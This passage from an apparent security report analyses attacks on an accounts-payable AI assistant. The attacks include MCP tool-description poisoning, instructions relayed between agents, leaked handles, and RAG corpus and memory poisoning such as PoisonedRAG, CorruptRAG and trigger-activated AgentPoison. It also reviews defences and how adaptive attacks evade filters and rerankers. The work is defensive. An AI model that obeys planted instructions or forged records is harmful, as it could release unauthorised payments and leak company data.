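Hasan and colleagues examined the code of 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found that 7.2% (roughly 137) had general security vulnerabilities and 5.5% (roughly 104) showed signs of tool poisoning. A company that picked ten of these servers at random would have about a 43% chance of getting at least one with signs of tool poisoning (1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). Companies don't choose at random, and suspicious code doesn't prove that anyone intended harm. Still, a department that lets staff connect any server they find has a real chance of connecting a bad one.

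### Agents that take instructions from other agents

A tool can itself be an agent. The converter's owner might replace its simple program with an agent that looks up rates and advises on when to pay. The manufacturer might also split its assistant into a mail agent and a payments agent. Each agent in the chain receives text from the one before it and may treat that text as a trusted request.

The NSA paper calls this an implicit trust relationship, in which one agent assumes that another's output is valid without checking it. It warns that tasks can pass between components without anyone validating their origin, scope or purpose. A summary can then act as an instruction, which is how a few attacks got past CaMeL when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with several agents.

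The danger comes from the fact that text and rights move differently. Suppose a supplier may submit a bill, the mail agent may read mail and submit bills, and the payments agent may submit bills, change bank details and release payments. A request from the supplier's email travels through both agents. If the payments agent simply trusts its colleague, the supplier's words now have the payments agent's full rights behind them. A safer rule would give the request only the rights that everyone along the chain has. Writing Rᵢ for the rights of party i,

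R(request) = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

where party 1 is whoever wrote the text. In this example the intersection contains one right, to submit a bill. This is the rule from Willison's exchange with Bista, applied at every step.

The rule has the same drawback as before, because a chain that follows it could never pay anyone. Authority for the payment has to come from somewhere else, such as a manager's approval in the accounting system. That approval must reach the payments agent directly, because an approval in the mail agent's summary has no more authority than the rest of the text.

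Companies also need to know afterwards who asked for what. Schneider notes that MCP doesn't by itself identify the user who started a request, so the accounting server may receive only "the assistant" as the requester. The Coalition for Secure AI wants every request to be traceable from the person or agent that began it, through any servers in between, to the tool that acted. It recommends token exchange, in which each component trades the clerk's token for a new one at the company's authorisation system instead of forwarding it. That system records who requested the action and who carried it out.

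Token exchange shows whose login is behind a request, but not who wrote the text that led to it. If a supplier's email tricks the mail agent, the resulting bill will still carry the clerk's name and every token will be valid. For this reason, the NSA paper also recommends treating each output as untrusted input to the next stage, even when it comes from a component the company has vetted. It suggests filtering for length, forbidden words and planted instructions, which has the usual weaknesses of such filters. A narrow format is more dependable. If the payments agent accepts only an amount, a currency and an invoice number, the mail agent can still pass on a wrong number, but not an instruction.

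### Which defence addresses which failure

The NSA paper and the Coalition for Secure AI both recommend many controls at once. The Coalition's paper, which its governing board approved on 8 January 2026, classes seven of 34 threats as specific to MCP, eight as older threats that take a new form there and 19 as conventional. These counts favour the view that the failures are familiar. But tool poisoning is among the seven, and the Coalition argues that existing frameworks fall short because they assume that components behave predictably.

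For the currency converter, the main controls work out as follows:

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved servers | Unknown servers and impostors | An approved firm that turns dishonest or suffers a break-in |
| Pinned description | Changes after approval | A description that was harmful from the start |
| Signed description or package | Tampering by a third party | Harmful text that the owner has signed |
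| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Reuse of a stolen or forwarded login | Misuse within the token's limits |
| Sandbox | A local server that reads files or runs other programs | Everything a remote server does on its own machines |
| Gateway | Calls to forbidden tools or addresses | Confidential data in a permitted call |
| Logs | Nothing in advance | – |

An approved list works only if staff can't go around it, so the NSA paper advises companies to scan their networks for unauthorised servers. It also advises checking that a project still has active maintainers, because developers have abandoned many popular servers.

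To pin a description, the company calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the text. The host recalculates the hash each time it fetches the description and stops if the hashes differ. Hirschberg recommends this for settings files too and points to direnv, a developer tool that works this way. The drawback is the time spent on reviews. In PromptArmor's six-week count, 37% of connectors changed, and at that rate a company with ten connectors would have to review about four every six weeks. Most of the changes would be harmless, so reviewers could tire of them, as people do of permission prompts.

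Unlike a hash, a signature proves that the text came from the converter's owner. This stops an impostor but not a malicious owner. The Coalition's most elaborate proposal is to run servers in hardware-protected environments that can prove which code they are running. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't help if the approved code has a vulnerability.

Sandboxes suit local servers, but the Coalition warns that containers, a common way of packaging programs, are not a strong security boundary on their own. The NSA paper favors a local server for private data because the data then stays inside the company. The code in a local converter can't easily change without an update, though it is the firm's code running on the manufacturer's machines. A remote converter keeps that code off the manufacturer's machines, but every request sends out some of the manufacturer's business information, and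 the tool's description can change overnight. A sandboxed local converter with no internet access would be safest, but it couldn't fetch the current exchange rate.

A gateway is a program that carries all traffic between the assistant and its servers. It can enforce the approved list, remove fields that the converter doesn't need and keep the logs in one place. The NSA paper says that MCP-aware security proxies are limited and still maturing, and advises caution with them. It recommends logging the exact inputs of each call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The Coalition also recommends recording the prompt that led to the call. With these logs, an investigator could see that the assistant began sending suppliers' names the day after the converter's description changed.

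None of these controls detects a false exchange rate from an approved server with an unchanged description. The closest remedy is the NSA paper's advice to check values against expected ranges, and the check is easy to write. If the accounting system rejected any rate more than 2% from a published daily rate, it would reject the conversion that returned $9,680 for the Portuguese invoice, and the server could add at most $176 without detection. The extra money would go to the supplier, so the fraud would pay only if the converter's owner and the supplier were working together. A careless error is more likely, and the same check would catch it.

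### The July 2026 revision and who has to enforce it

In May 2026 the NSA paper concluded that MCP's security depended on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The MCP project published the protocol's largest revision two months later. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems that use MCP, argued in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves even more of the security work to the companies that use the protocol. Kale's argument focused on the end of sessions.

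A session let the server track what belonged to it. Now, a server that needs to keep information between calls issues a handle, a short string that the model includes in its next request. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement presents this as an improvement because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

Kale sees the same feature as a weakness, because a planted instruction can exploit anything in the model's context. Suppose the accounting server issues a handle for a half-finished bill. The converter's description could induce the assistant to include that handle in its next request for a rate, which would reveal it to the converter's owner. The owner could then alter the bill if the accounting server accepts the handle from anyone, but not if the server also checks that the request comes from the assistant's own login. The protocol permits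 either design, so the manufacturer's safety depends on how its finance-systems staff wrote the server.

Kale raises a second concern about MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server supply an interactive page for the host to display. An attacker could use a tool to store a script that runs when somebody opens the page. The page runs in a sandbox, which limits the damage, but it appears inside an application that also has access to the company's other servers. Network monitoring may miss the attack because the script runs on the user's computer.

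The criticism is fair about handles but too broad for the whole revision, which also tightens several rules. Clients must now verify which authorisation system issued a login response before they use it, and they may not reuse one system's credentials with another. Each request over the web must name the tool in a header, a label in front of the message, so a gateway can block a tool without opening the message. The header doesn't include the tool's inputs, so a gateway that reads only headers would let through the request to the converter's tool, even though it contains the supplier's name.

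Servers must also return their tool lists in a consistent order. The project introduced this rule to help clients store the lists, but it should also make it easier to compare the current list with the approved one.

The July revision has made some earlier advice out of date. In January the Coalition for Secure AI recommended "roots", a feature that gives a server a list of the folders it may use, to help defend against servers that read too much. It also recommended a method of automatic registration for clients that a company couldn't register in advance. The revision deprecates both, along with the protocol's own logging feature. Roots and logging will keep working for at least twelve months, but new systems shouldn't adopt them, and companies that relied on the protocol for their logs will have to collect them another way.

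More changes are likely. The Model Context Protocol project's security group is working with others on isolating local servers, labels showing how far to trust a tool, and "interceptors", which would inspect calls while an agent runs. For now, the manufacturer has to ask the converter's owner which version of the protocol the server uses, and test for itself whether the server refuses a token meant for the accounting system.

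## Is a poisoned document collection a form of prompt injection?

The manufacturer writes its own payment policies, so its assistant has more reason to rely on them than on a supplier's email or the currency converter's tool description. Suppose a dishonest employee wants the assistant to pay the $8,800 invoice without a manager's approval. The employee could add a sentence to a policy document telling the assistant to skip approval for that supplier. Or the employee could raise the approval limit in the document from $5,000 to $50,000 without adding any instruction to the assistant.

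Both edits are corpus poisoning, a term that describes how the text reaches the model. "Prompt injection" describes how the text works once it is there, so one document can be both. The order to skip approval is both, but whether the false limit also counts as prompt injection is disputed.

Researchers mostly distinguish poisoned document collections from prompt injection. Munir and colleagues call prompt injection "related but distinct" because their poisoned passages contain a false fact and no instruction. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misleading evidence from documents that carry instructions, though it classes both as attacks on the accuracy of answers. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists data poisoning and indirect attacks as separate threats to the same stage, the building of the document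 index.

Zou and colleagues considered attacking a RAG system by planting an instruction to give a certain answer to a certain question. They thought this would work less well than planting a false passage, partly because injection methods ignore whether the system will retrieve the text and partly because detectors find planted instructions easily. The point about detectors is weaker now, because Nasr and colleagues later got adaptive attacks past most of the detectors they tried. The point about retrieval still holds, since any poisoned document must be retrieved before it can affect the answer.

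### What a poisoned passage has to achieve

Zou and colleagues set two conditions for a poisoned passage. Under the retrieval condition, the passage must be among the k passages that the system picks for the question. Under the generation condition, it must lead the model to the attacker's answer, which they take to mean that the model would give that answer if given only that passage. Mu and colleagues add that the passage must override the model's prior knowledge.

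Suppose the employee can add documents to the collection but can't edit the official policy. In the earlier example with two numbers per vector, the genuine passage on approval limits scored 0.96 against the clerk's question, and the one on payment terms scored 0.80. If a forged passage scored 0.98, a system with k = 2 would give the model the forged and genuine limits but not the payment terms. The forged passage would have met the retrieval condition, but the model could still answer with either $50,000 or $5,000.

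An employee who can edit the official passage can poison the collection much more easily, because the edited passage keeps its high retrieval rank and no genuine limit remains to contradict it.

A poisoned passage has to be retrieved and then change the answer, so the attack's success rate is the product of two rates. If the system retrieved the passage for 90% of the questions the attacker targeted, and the passage then changed the answer 80% of the time, the attack would work 72% of the time. A test that measures only one of these rates can mislead. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, edited poisoned medical passages to remove the features that filters detected. Their own filter then missed every edited passage it examined, which looks like total failure, but the search had retrieved only 18% of the edited passages.

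### Five passages among 2.7 million

Zou and colleagues presented their attack, PoisonedRAG, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. For each target question, they chose a false answer and added five passages to a collection of 2,681,468. They assumed an attacker who couldn't read the collection and had no access to the search model or to the language model that wrote the answers. The system gave the false answer to 97% of the questions, though the paper's summary puts the figure at 90%.

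Five passages are 0.0005% of a collection of a million, and in this experiment they were less than 0.0002%. But the model reads only the top k passages retrieved for a question, so if k is five, the poisoned passages can be everything it gets. Kumar and Sahaym checked this with the passages that Zou and colleagues had released, and for 86 of 100 questions, all of the top five were poisoned. A company's risk therefore depends on the share of poisoned passages among those its system retrieves for a given question, and the share of all its documents that are poisoned is a poor guide to that risk.

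Other researchers have had less success with the same attack. On questions from the same source (Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches), *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports getting the false answer 72.6% of the time, and Munir and colleagues report 67%. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which allowed only one poisoned passage among ten, reports 38% to 40%, depending on the model. The tests differ in their models, number of passages and scoring. The 97% figure shows how often the attack can succeed in favourable conditions, not how often it would succeed against a typical system.

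In all of these tests, the researchers chose the questions in advance. Yang and colleagues picked 500 with clear, short answers and left out open-ended ones. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 33 assume that the attacker knows the exact targets beforehand. The other 31 cover broader attacks, such as slanting every answer about a topic, but only two of 56 defence papers address these.

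For many company systems, it's unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the question. The assumption is more realistic for accounts payable, because the assistant looks up the approval rule for every large invoice. The employee wouldn't know how the assistant will word its search, but the search is always about that rule.

### Single documents, blocked answers and poisoned memories

Later attacks need fewer documents. CorruptRAG uses only one per question and presents the false answer as a correction. According to Yang and colleagues, one version says the right answer is outdated and has been replaced by the attacker's. Real policies also get replaced, so the assistant can't treat every notice of a new approval limit as suspicious. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes another single-document attack, AuthChain, which also works on questions that require several linked facts. Kumar and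 Sahaym note that AuthChain adds signs of authority and dates to the text. A forged policy would naturally have both.

Some poisoned documents are meant to prevent an answer rather than change it. Xu and colleagues describe two methods, Blocker and MutedRAG, that make the system refuse legitimate questions. If the assistant couldn't get an approval limit from the policy documents, it might hold every invoice. The manufacturer would then pay its suppliers late, but someone would notice the problem.

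A defence can accidentally have the same effect. TrustRAG is a filter that removes groups of closely similar passages. Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the top five passages for each of 100 questions. For 84 of the questions, it removed all five because the attack had filled the list, which left the model with no passages to use. This is safer than a false answer, but the attacker has still stopped the system from answering.

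An agent's memory is a document collection that the agent writes for itself and often searches the same way it searches other documents. Xu and colleagues list three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in an agent's memory to affect its later plans or actions. Tran and colleagues explain that AgentPoison stays dormant until a request contains a particular trigger. Spot checks with ordinary requests would therefore probably miss it.

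The assistant's memory is harder to protect than a policy folder. The manufacturer can restrict editing of the folder to two people, but anyone whose text reaches the assistant may influence what it saves. A supplier's email might get the assistant to save a note that the supplier has standing approval. That step is a prompt injection, like the July test in which an agent stored an email's instructions. Months later, the assistant retrieves the note from its own records and treats it as true. A filter that looks for instructions won't find any at that point, because the note contains only a false statement.

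### How close the tests come to a company's documents

Zou and colleagues mention that an insider could add text to a company's private database, but nearly all the evidence comes from public question sets. Zou, Munir, Yang, Quan and their respective colleagues all used the same three sets, which consist mostly of general-knowledge questions. Kumar and Sahaym also tested medical texts, financial questions and legal contracts, in collections of about 21,000 to 34,000 documents. These collections are closer to a company's files in size and subject, but they are still public.

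The closest case in a workplace product comes from ConfusedPilot, a 2024 study of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Tran and colleagues report that Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that its owner had supposedly deleted. Xu and colleagues classify ConfusedPilot as an attack that plants instructions in a company's documents. The best evidence from a workplace product therefore concerns leaks and planted instructions rather than false facts. None of these works reports a company losing money because its RAG system relied on a forged document.

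Company documents differ from the test collections in ways that could help an attacker. Many web pages state who runs a well-known firm, and the model may already know, but the manufacturer's approval limit may appear in only one document, and the model has no earlier knowledge of it. However, a stranger can edit Wikipedia but can't normally edit the manufacturer's policy folder, so an attack on a company's collection is probably harder to start. Once started, it is probably also harder to detect from the text alone.

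### Control over what enters the collection

In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that begin by changing the stored content, but only four of the 56 defence papers describe defences that act at that point. This may be partly because restricting who can edit a folder is useful but routine IT work that offers little new to research.

Defences at each stage affect the two edits to the payment policy as follows:

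| Stage | Control | Order to the assistant | False approval limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding documents | Few editors, a second person's approval | Stops everyone except a dishonest or hacked editor | The same |
| Storing documents | Records of author, date and approval | Expose text from an unknown source | The same |
| Retrieval | Search limited by permissions and folder | Keeps out documents from elsewhere | The same |
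| Filtering | Detector for planted instructions | Catches some | Has nothing to detect |
| Filtering | Reranker or filter for unusual text | Catches text that reads oddly | Misses a well-written rule |
| Answering | Separate answers, then a vote | Confines the order to one vote | Fails if few genuine passages state the limit |
| Afterwards | Tracing | Finds the document after the harm | The same, if someone notices |

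The controls in the first three rows are cheap, and they treat the two edits alike because they don't depend on what the text says. Suppose 300 employees can save files to a shared drive that the assistant searches, but only two can edit the finance department's policy folder. If the assistant searches only that folder for payment rules, the number of people who could plant one falls from 300 to two. Requiring a second person to approve each edit would prevent either of those two from doing it alone.

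Records of where a rule came from help people check it. Xu and colleagues describe D-RAG, which controls access to the collection and records where documents came from, and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, which links an answer cryptographically to its evidence. A simpler version would show the clerk the policy's name, version number and approver. Such records prove where a rule came from but not that it is right, so they wouldn't reveal that the head of finance had typed $50,000 by mistake.

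Some systems also rank passages by the reliability of their source, but the evidence for this is weak so far. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the source labels happened to separate poisoned from clean documents perfectly, so the researchers drew no conclusions from their results on source trust.

Retrieval that respects permissions gives the model only documents that the user is allowed to read. It mainly protects secrets, and checking permissions at each search might have prevented leaks of the kind ConfusedPilot found. It does less to prevent false answers, because the clerk is supposed to have access to the payment policy. For false answers, the permissions that matter are the ones that control who can write or edit documents.

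### What filters and rerankers catch

Once a poisoned document is in the collection, a system can still try to keep it from the model. Many systems include a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the list. Yang and colleagues tested one that chose five passages from 100 candidates. They had trained it further on ordinary questions and documents, with no examples of attacks. It still turned out to be a fairly good defence:

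| Attack | Success without reranker | Success with reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, simpler version | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| Attack adapted to rerankers | 82.2% | 72.2% |

All of these results use five poisoned documents per question, although CorruptRAG needs only one. The reranker seems to penalise passages that read badly as answers to the question, whether they give an instruction or make a false claim. The planted instruction almost stopped working, and the simpler CorruptRAG text, which makes a false claim, lost just as much of its effect. When a language model rewrote that claim more fluently, the attack regained some of its effect.

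Yang and colleagues then wrote passages to suit what rerankers favour, and the attack's success rate returned to 72.2%. With only one document per question, it was still 58.6%. This version of the attack requires access to the reranker or a similar one, which is realistic because many are free to download. A version without that access succeeded 63.0% of the time with five documents. They also added two published defences to the reranker. RobustRAG reduced the adapted attack's success rate only to 69.2%, and TrustRAG only to 48.0%. The time per question rose from about two seconds to 15 with RobustRAG and ten with TrustRAG.

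The system in these tests used a small language model and, when nobody was attacking it, answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly under the study's strict scoring. The study can't show whether a better model would resist more of the false passages or make better use of whatever it receives, including forgeries.

Published results for other filters may overstate how well they work. The code that Zou and colleagues released puts the attacker's question, word for word, at the start of every poisoned passage, so a filter can test well just by detecting the question. Kumar and Sahaym built a detector that relies almost entirely on this. On the general-knowledge questions, it caught every poisoned passage and wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean ones.

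They then deleted the question from each passage and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of the passages, but RAGuard, a published filter they rebuilt for the test, missed 76.3% of them, up from 19.1%. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, eight used passages with the question inside and five used passages with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. Twelve of the 21 didn't report how often the defence would block genuine documents at the setting meant for use.

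The title *Ranking Is Not Deciding* refers to another weakness in these evaluations. Researchers often grade a filter by how reliably it scores poisoned passages as more suspicious than clean ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. But a filter in use also needs a threshold above which it blocks a passage. A filter that scores poisoned passages 0.3 and clean ones 0.1 ranks them perfectly, but it blocks nothing if its threshold is 0.5.

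Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical passages to normal length with meaningless text and tested their own filter on them. The filter missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages, but its AUROC was still 0.953, so a company that saw only the AUROC would have thought the filter worked. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, the filter would have missed 32.1%.

Some filters held up better. TrustRAG's released code removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages with the question in place and 98.0% without it, when it had ten passages to choose from. It looks for passages that resemble one another, which works against PoisonedRAG because that attack uses five similar ones, but a single forged policy would have no similar passages for it to detect. TrustRAG also removed about 12% of the clean passages, and in a policy folder one of those might be the only statement of the genuine limit. Kumar and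 Sahaym's evidence is also limited, since their main tests used only 40 questions per collection and their own versions of most of the defences.

Munir and colleagues' filter combines three checks. One groups passages with a second embedding model, one looks for the question at the start of a passage, and one uses a language model to check whether a passage contradicts the model's existing knowledge. In the default setting, the filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%. When the attacker reworded the text to avoid the filter, the success rate rose to 32%. Running the language-model check every time reduced it to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

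That check would do little to protect payment rules. A model may have learned who runs a famous company, but it hasn't learned the manufacturer's approval limit, and the check keeps any passage it can't evaluate.

### A vote among ten passages

RobustRAG, which Tran and colleagues class as isolation-based, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. An instruction in one passage can then affect only the answer drawn from that passage, whereas in a shared context it might affect how the model treats all the other passages.

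Suppose the system retrieves ten passages that each state an approval limit, and takes the majority. If two are forged, eight answers give $5,000 and two give $50,000, so the genuine limit wins. If six are forged, the genuine limit loses by four votes to six. With g genuine passages that state the right limit and f forged ones that state the same false limit, the right answer wins when

g > f

Passages that don't mention the limit aren't counted in the vote. This is a serious problem for company policies, because the manufacturer may have only one document that states its approval limit. The other nine passages would cover topics such as payment terms and travel expenses. One forged document would be enough to tie the vote, and two would be enough to decide it. If the employee edited the official policy instead, g would be zero.

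Copies of the rule in a staff handbook and in training slides would raise g, but any that still gave last year's limit would split the genuine vote. For a company's own rules, it makes more sense to designate one authoritative document and protect it than to count how many documents agree.

Methods of this kind sometimes come with a certified guarantee, a proof that no poisoned text within a stated limit could change the result. Xu and colleagues report that RobustRAG could certify correct answers to 69% to 71% of questions in a multiple-choice test, but only 31% to 38% in the version without multiple choice.

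RAGSentinel, by Quan and colleagues, has a guarantee of a different kind. A second model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and the software measures how much each passage shifts the model's internal state. It subtracts what all the passages have in common, finds the centre of the remaining shifts and discards the passages farthest from it. At most half of the passages go on to the model that writes the answer. The researchers prove that this removes every poisoned passage under three main assumptions:

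- Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned.
- The genuine passages shift the model's internal state in similar directions.
- Every poisoned passage shifts it in a clearly different direction from every genuine one.

The proof also requires a large enough gap between genuine and poisoned passages. With one poisoned passage in ten, PoisonedRAG succeeded 3% to 11% of the time against RAGSentinel, compared with 32% to 61% against an undefended system. With two in ten, it succeeded less than 14% of the time against RAGSentinel. With four or more, the defended system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

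Some attacks still succeeded with only one poisoned passage. Genuine passages were in a clear majority in those tests, so if the false answers came from poison that got through, one of the proof's other conditions must have failed. A company couldn't check those conditions for a real question, because it would have to know which passages were poisoned. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false document will stand out in the way the proof requires.

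The method also reduced accuracy for one of the three models when nobody was attacking, from 76% to 61% on one question set and from 86% to 72% on another. The larger problem for the manufacturer is that passages about travel expenses and payment terms can't be expected to agree on an approval limit, so the genuine policy could be the one that stands out.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If the earlier controls fail, the company can still find the document that caused the wrong answer, provided the system records which passages it used. Suppose an auditor discovers that the assistant released the $8,800 payment without a manager's approval. The log shows a passage with a $50,000 limit, and the document's history shows who changed it and when. The finance staff can then restore the old version and list every payment that relied on the false one. This requires no new technology, but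 somebody first has to notice that a payment was wrong.

RAGForensics, a published tracing method, also starts from an answer that someone suspects. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRACE, which runs before the model answers and looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur in several of the retrieved passages. In tests with three models, TRACE at its most sensitive setting flagged 95% to 100% of poisoned sets, while the paper's version of RAGForensics flagged 85% to 99%. TRACE often revealed the planted answer as well, which would tell the finance staff what to look for.

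TRACE's main drawback is false alarms. At a more balanced setting, it flagged 13% of ordinary clean sets. When at least three genuine passages supported the same answer, it flagged 39%, though Chen and colleagues had only 17 such sets to test. Companies want their policies to agree, so a consistent collection could produce more false alarms than an inconsistent one. TRACE also relies on the same words recurring in several passages, so a single forged policy might not trigger it.

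### Which false payment rule is an injection?

The instruction to skip approval is an indirect prompt injection that arrives through the document collection. It works only if the assistant obeys someone with no authority to instruct it. The false $50,000 limit would deceive even a model that never obeyed planted instructions, so it isn't an injection in that sense.

Policies blur the distinction because a policy is a kind of instruction. A forged rule that bills up to $50,000 need no approval could be read as a false report of what the company has decided or as a command to pay. On the second reading, every forged rule would be an injection. But the company wants its assistant to follow the rules in that folder, and an assistant that ignored them would be useless for paying invoices. The model therefore worked as intended, and the failure was that someone changed a rule without authority.

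To classify a real incident, the manufacturer could ask whether a careful clerk with the same document would have made the same mistake. A clerk would be puzzled by an order addressed to an AI assistant and would probably report it, but would believe a false limit in the official policy. By this test, a CorruptRAG-style notice that the old limit has expired is a false fact, since a clerk would probably accept it too. A document that blocks answers is an injection if it orders the model to refuse, but not if it gives three conflicting limits so that nobody can tell which applies.

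The difference affects what a defence can achieve. Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injections or training a model to behave well can reduce harm after a document reaches the model, but neither can prevent corpus poisoning by itself. An employee could also put the order and the false limit in the same document. If a filter removed only the order, the assistant would still apply the $50,000 limit and pay the invoice without asking a manager.

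## Does each risk need its own treatment plan?

A filter against planted instructions and a rule about who may edit payment policies can protect the same $8,800, but different people would have to run them. The manufacturer could write three treatment plans, each with its own owner and budget, or one longer plan that covers all three risks. The main standards allow either approach.

### What the standards ask for

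ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. Under clause 6.1.3, an organisation chooses how to treat its AI risks, decides which controls it needs and compares them with a reference list. It then writes a "statement of applicability" justifying each control it has included or left out, and formulates "an AI risk treatment plan". Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the residual risks. Clause 8.3 requires the organisation to check that the treatments work and to update the plan if they don't.

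The singular "plan" proves little, since one plan can have many parts. The examples in the standard's guidance matter more. They include data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion (working out a model's training data from its answers) as security threats specific to AI. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention prompt injection. The currency converter would come under the controls on suppliers, and the policy documents under those on data quality and origin. A company working from the reference list would therefore find two of its three risks under other names and have to add the third, prompt injection.

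ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security, has a similar clause. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* notes that organisations can design their own controls or take them from any source, so a company can add controls for AI. The standard also requires each management review to cover the plan's status. According to *ISO 27001:2022 Clause 6.1.3 Information Security Risk Treatment*, a guide by the consultancy High Table, the risk owners approve the plan and accept the residual risk. One plan can therefore have several owners.

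*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, gives separate duties to developers, to the "system operators" who deploy an AI system, and to the "data custodians" who control data permissions and integrity. The manufacturer would be a system operator, and the finance staff who keep the payment policies would be data custodians. This gives some support for separate owners. ETSI also requires an incident management plan and a recovery plan for an AI system, but neither is specific to one type of attack. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection. The document defines data poisoning as tampering with training data, which leaves out a forged payment policy.

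The voluntary NIST AI Risk Management Framework is more general. Under it, organisations set the level of risk management by their risk tolerance, write policies, and periodically review the results with clear roles. NIST has matched these points to the treatment clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

NIST is also preparing control overlays for AI, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of security controls adapted from a general baseline. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five overlays, divided by use: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The page was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accounts-payable assistant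 and all three of its risks would fall under the single-agent overlay. So far the page offers only an outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) released for discussion in January. The finished overlays will be optional for most companies, since NIST invites organisations to use whichever suggestions apply to them.

None of these documents requires or forbids a company to separate the three risks, and they give little help with the details. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 don't yet cover MCP threats in detail. They work for companies that sell compliance and security products, but the texts of both documents support their claim. They also use three categories, but a false approval limit doesn't fit any of them: attackers who plant instructions in data, attackers who distribute compromised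 servers, and agents that overstep their role.

### A catalogue that separates the risks

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), whose members include financial firms, publishes a catalogue that matches the three classes more closely. The third version of its *AI Governance Framework*, dated 26 October 2026, lists 24 risks along with mitigations. The table pairs the most relevant risks with the mitigations closest to them in subject.

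| FINOS entry | What it covers | Closest mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions from a user or hidden in emails, reports and uploaded documents | Firewalls and filters around the model |
| MCP server supply-chain compromise | False data, hidden logic, malicious updates, stolen credentials | Security governance for MCP servers |
| Data poisoning | Tampering with training data, including data from outside feeds | Access control for AI data |
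| Multi-agent trust boundary violations | Harmful data or borrowed privileges passing between agents | Isolation of agents from one another |
| Information leaked to vector store | Leaks from the retrieval system's store, and false entries in it | Filtering of source documents; source permissions carried over |

The first two entries match two of the manufacturer's risks well. FINOS's *Prompt Injection* says the attack typically needs no special privileges, while FINOS's *MCP Server Supply Chain Compromise* attributes its risk to poor vetting, weak update control and overreliance on a single server. One of its examples is a market-data server that returns false prices, a larger-scale version of the currency converter's false exchange rate. The mitigation in FINOS's *MCP Server Security Governance* covers supply-chain checks, secure connections, data validation and continuous monitoring.

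The catalogue has no separate entry for corpus poisoning. Its data-poisoning entry concerns training, so it doesn't cover a forged payment policy in a finance department's document collection. PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack on document collections, appears under the entry on leaks from the vector store. FINOS's *Data Filtering From External Knowledge Bases* is mostly about keeping confidential material out of the system, though it also mentions manipulation. The catalogue supports separating tool servers from prompt injection, but it offers only weak support for treating corpus poisoning as a separate class.

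A plan for tool servers would also need to distinguish local servers from remote ones, as FINOS does. A local MCP server runs with the user's own privileges and usually without authentication, so FINOS warns against assuming that the controls for remote servers apply to it. If the converter's owner replaced the remote service with a program on the clerk's computer, the manufacturer would have to rewrite part of its plan, even though the supplier and the risk class stayed the same.

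### A plan for each class

The following plan is for the accounts-payable assistant. The last column contains what all three classes share.

| | Prompt injection | Tool-server trust | Corpus poisoning | Shared by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Chief information security officer | Head of procurement | Head of finance | Finance-systems manager, for the assistant's permissions |
| Preventive control | Separate models for reading and planning; filters on incoming mail | Vetting; approved list; pinned descriptions | Two editors; second person's approval for each change | Minimal permissions; payment limits enforced by the accounting system |
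| Detection | Alerts on blocked or unusual tool calls | Alerts on changed descriptions; range check on exchange rates | Alerts on changed payment rules; comparison with the signed original | Logs of each action and the text behind it |
| Test | Repeated emails that adapt to the defences | A test server that changes its description and tries another server's token | A false limit in a copy of the collection | An exercise in which an attack crosses from one class to another |
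| Response | Quarantine the message and look for similar ones | Disconnect the server and replace credentials | Restore the approved version and rebuild the index | Suspend payments, call the bank, check the assistant's memory |
| Residual risk | False amounts within the limits | Misuse of data the server needs; small errors in rates | A false rule that both editors accept | Harmful actions that look normal |

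The shared column lists controls that limit what the assistant can do, regardless of what misled it. The other columns mostly list work that only one department can do well. For example, the security officer can't tell whether $50,000 is the right approval limit, and the head of finance has no reason to know what a tool description is.

Catalogues for engineers make similar divisions. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, for example, has advice specific to tool connectors, such as auditing them for hard-coded passwords. It refers to a separate control for the integrity of data added to the model's context.

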